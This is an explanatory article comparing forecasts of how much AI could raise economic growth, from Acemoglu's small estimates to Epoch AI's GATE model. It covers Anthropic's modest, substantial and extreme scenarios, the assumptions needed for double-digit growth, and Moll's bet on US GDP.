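GDP can also overstate AI's benefits. It includes new equipment at full price and subtracts nothing as the equipment loses value. AI chips become outdated quickly, so a growing share of the investment may only replace old chips.

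### From 4% a year to 100%

The table shows what different growth rates would mean if they lasted. The forecasts come from economists Moll and Imas, writing in September 2026. Amodei's figure appeared in the *New York Times* in February 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* refers to the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote about the 2030s in a post that Elon Musk endorsed.

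| Growth per year | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | Recent trend |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times | Moll and Imas (4–5%) |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times | Amodei, low end |
| 15% | 8.1 times | 66 times | Amodei, high end |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times | Aschenbrenner ("and beyond") |
| 100% | 33,000 times | 1 billion times | Douglas |

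Moll and Imas recommend deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. Doubling income in that time takes growth of only 4.7% a year. They describe annual growth of 4–5% over the next 10 to 15 years as a reasonable baseline, though not a forecast, and consider rates above 10% extremely unlikely in that period.

Their exercise is a useful check, but it is weaker evidence against forecasts of a short burst of fast growth. If growth stayed at 2% for ten years and then rose to 15% for five, income after 15 years would be only about 2.5 times its starting level. A forecast of 15% growth is therefore hard to assess without knowing when the fast growth starts and how long it lasts.

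*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 published estimates, most of them far lower. The lowest is from the economist Daron Acemoglu. The Penn Wharton Budget Model (a research group at the University of Pennsylvania) and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) also expect small gains. The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects larger ones. The highest estimates come from a model by Korinek and Suh, in which machines take over all work, and from Epoch AI's *GATE*.

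| Forecast | Published | Period | Effect on yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | 10 years | +0.07 points (total factor productivity) |
| Penn Wharton | 2025 | to 2035 | +0.15 points (GDP) |
| OECD | 2024 | 10 years | +0.25 to 0.6 points (total factor productivity) |
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | 10 years after wide adoption | +1.5 points (labour productivity) |
| Korinek and Suh | 2024 | full automation within 20 years | growth of about 18% |
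| *GATE* | 2025 | by 2035 | growth of 30% (world output) |

The estimates measure different things, so small differences between them mean little. The two largest also depend on the particular assumptions of the models that produced them. Cunningham says that *GATE*'s lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally expect growth of 30% over the next ten years.

More discussion has not brought the two camps together. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament on whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The median AI expert initially put the probability at 25%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) put it at 5%. After the two groups exchanged arguments, the experts' median was still 25% and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5%. In a follow-up,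 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours studying the other side's case, but their views still did not converge. The article concludes that the arguments on both sides are too weak to overcome different starting beliefs.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues use one model to show which assumptions lead to small effects and which to large ones, but they don't assign probabilities to their scenarios. The growth figures are for the 12 months up to the start of 2030.

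| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost reduction each time | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

All three scenarios start from the same position in mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027, so today's weak productivity evidence is compatible with any of them.

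The 15.4% growth in the extreme scenario comes mostly from automating existing office and professional work very quickly. Faster research contributes little by 2030, when the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. The model leaves out robots and stops in 2030, so it does not show whether such growth could continue once AI had taken over most of this work.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public version of the scenarios, lists criticisms from outside economists. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what is already visible. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

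Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults and put their answers into the model. The median result was 5.3% growth in 2030, close to the substantial scenario, but only 3,259 people answered every question needed for the calculation.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively and accept that standard growth theory allows an economy to double every year. They doubt the economy will grow that fast soon because they argue that five assumptions would all have to hold. The table lists the assumptions and some ways each could fail.

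| Assumption | How it could fail | Would cheaper AI workers help? |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates work quickly across the whole economy | Firms reorganise slowly, or physical work still needs people | Partly |
| Spending stays high on what AI produces | Buyers spend more on personal services or scarce materials | Little |
| People buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it | Workers lose income, or firms expect weak sales | Little |
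| AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much value | Attackers disrupt banks or power grids | No, because attackers could also run more AI |
| AI research makes technology advance explosively | Ideas get harder to find, or experiments take too long | Yes, if experiments can expand too |

The assumption about spending matters because GDP growth is roughly an average of growth in each industry, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose the output of automated industries grows by 25% a year and everything else by 1%. If people spend 40% of their money on the automated industries, the economy grows by 10.6%. If those products become cheaper and their share falls to 15%, the economy grows by only 4.6%, although the automated industries are expanding as fast as before.

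Cyber incidents are probably the weakest of the five objections. An attack that cut output by 5% would lower growth in that year, but growth would be faster than usual during the recovery. Only repeated damage, or strict limits on AI in response to it, could keep growth below 10% for long.

Growth can reach 10% in a single year without all five assumptions holding. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, it does so with almost no contribution from faster innovation in the wider economy, although Anthropic thinks the scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth can reach 30% with no technological progress at all if AI workers are cheap enough. Explosive research matters more for keeping growth high after the initial gains from automation run out.

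A list of five conditions can also make an outcome look less likely than it is, because the conditions are connected. If they were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be only 33%. But robots that could do most physical work, for example, would both speed up automation and leave people fewer human-made services to spend their money on.

### The bet

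Moll has bet money on this view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out terms that he and four others agreed in August. The fast-growth side wins if official US GDP per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The comparison is with the peak so that an ordinary recovery from a recession doesn't count. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each against a total of $200,000 from Andrew Ho.

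At odds of four to one, betting on fast growth makes sense only for someone who thinks that side has more than a 20% chance of winning. That is a bold view, given that the median expert in the 2022 tournament gave similar growth in world output a 25% chance of happening by 2100. But the bet is a poor test of Moll and Imas's baseline. Moll would still win if income per person grew by 14% a year from 2027 to 2033, which would make Americans 2.5 times as rich. He would also win if most of AI's benefits were free and never entered GDP.

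### What each forecast assumes about cost, hardware and people

The forecasts differ in how much they depend on cheap running and ample hardware:

| Forecast | Cost of running AI | Supply of hardware | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, +0.07 points | Low enough to pay off in 23% of the tasks AI can do | Not a separate limit | More than 95% of tasks |
| Moll and Imas, 4–5% | Not their main objection | Scarce physical inputs can limit growth | Messy jobs and services that people want from a person |
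| Anthropic's extreme scenario, 15.4% | 55% below the cost of a worker | Capital stock 56% larger than without AI | 70% of today's labour tasks |
| Korinek and Suh, about 18% | Machines become cheap relative to people | Computing power keeps growing fast | None after 20 years |
| *GATE*, 30% | Falls as algorithms and chips improve | Investment can exceed 10% of world output | A shrinking share of tasks |

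Running cost has a large effect on Acemoglu's estimate. He assumes that AI can do 20% of tasks, that automating 23% of those will be profitable within ten years, and that this will save 27% of their labour cost. Labour accounts for a little over half of the cost of a task, so the gain is 0.71% over the decade. If AI cost nothing to run and needed no supervision, firms would automate the whole 20% and save all the labour cost, and the gain would be about 11%, or 1.1 points a year. That is about 16 times his estimate, but growth would still be far below 10% a year because AI could do only a fifth of the work.

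The same is true of the gap between Anthropic's modest and extreme scenarios. Under the productivity formula, AI's direct effect is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario because AI can affect 2.5 times as many tasks, people use it for three times as large a share of those tasks, and the logarithmic saving per use is 2.7 times as large. Only the saving is directly about cost, though lower costs would also encourage use. The supply of capital, including chips, matters less in this model. When Korinek and colleagues vary how readily it expands, the extreme scenario's GDP gain ranges from 21% to 43%, compared with 1.6% in the modest scenario.

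The insiders' figures are harder to break down because they don't come from a published model. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" already assumes plentiful chips. For the whole economy to double every year, as Douglas forecasts, factories, buildings and power supplies would also have to grow about as fast, unless people came to spend most of their money on things software can provide.

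*GATE* depends most on expanding hardware. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth in the model can exceed 20% when AI does only 30% of tasks, but growth above 30% requires AI to do roughly 50% to 70% of them. These rates are possible partly because investment in the model is set at the level that would be best for households in the long run, about $25 trillion for 2025 alone. The five largest technology investors actually spent a little over $400 billion that year.
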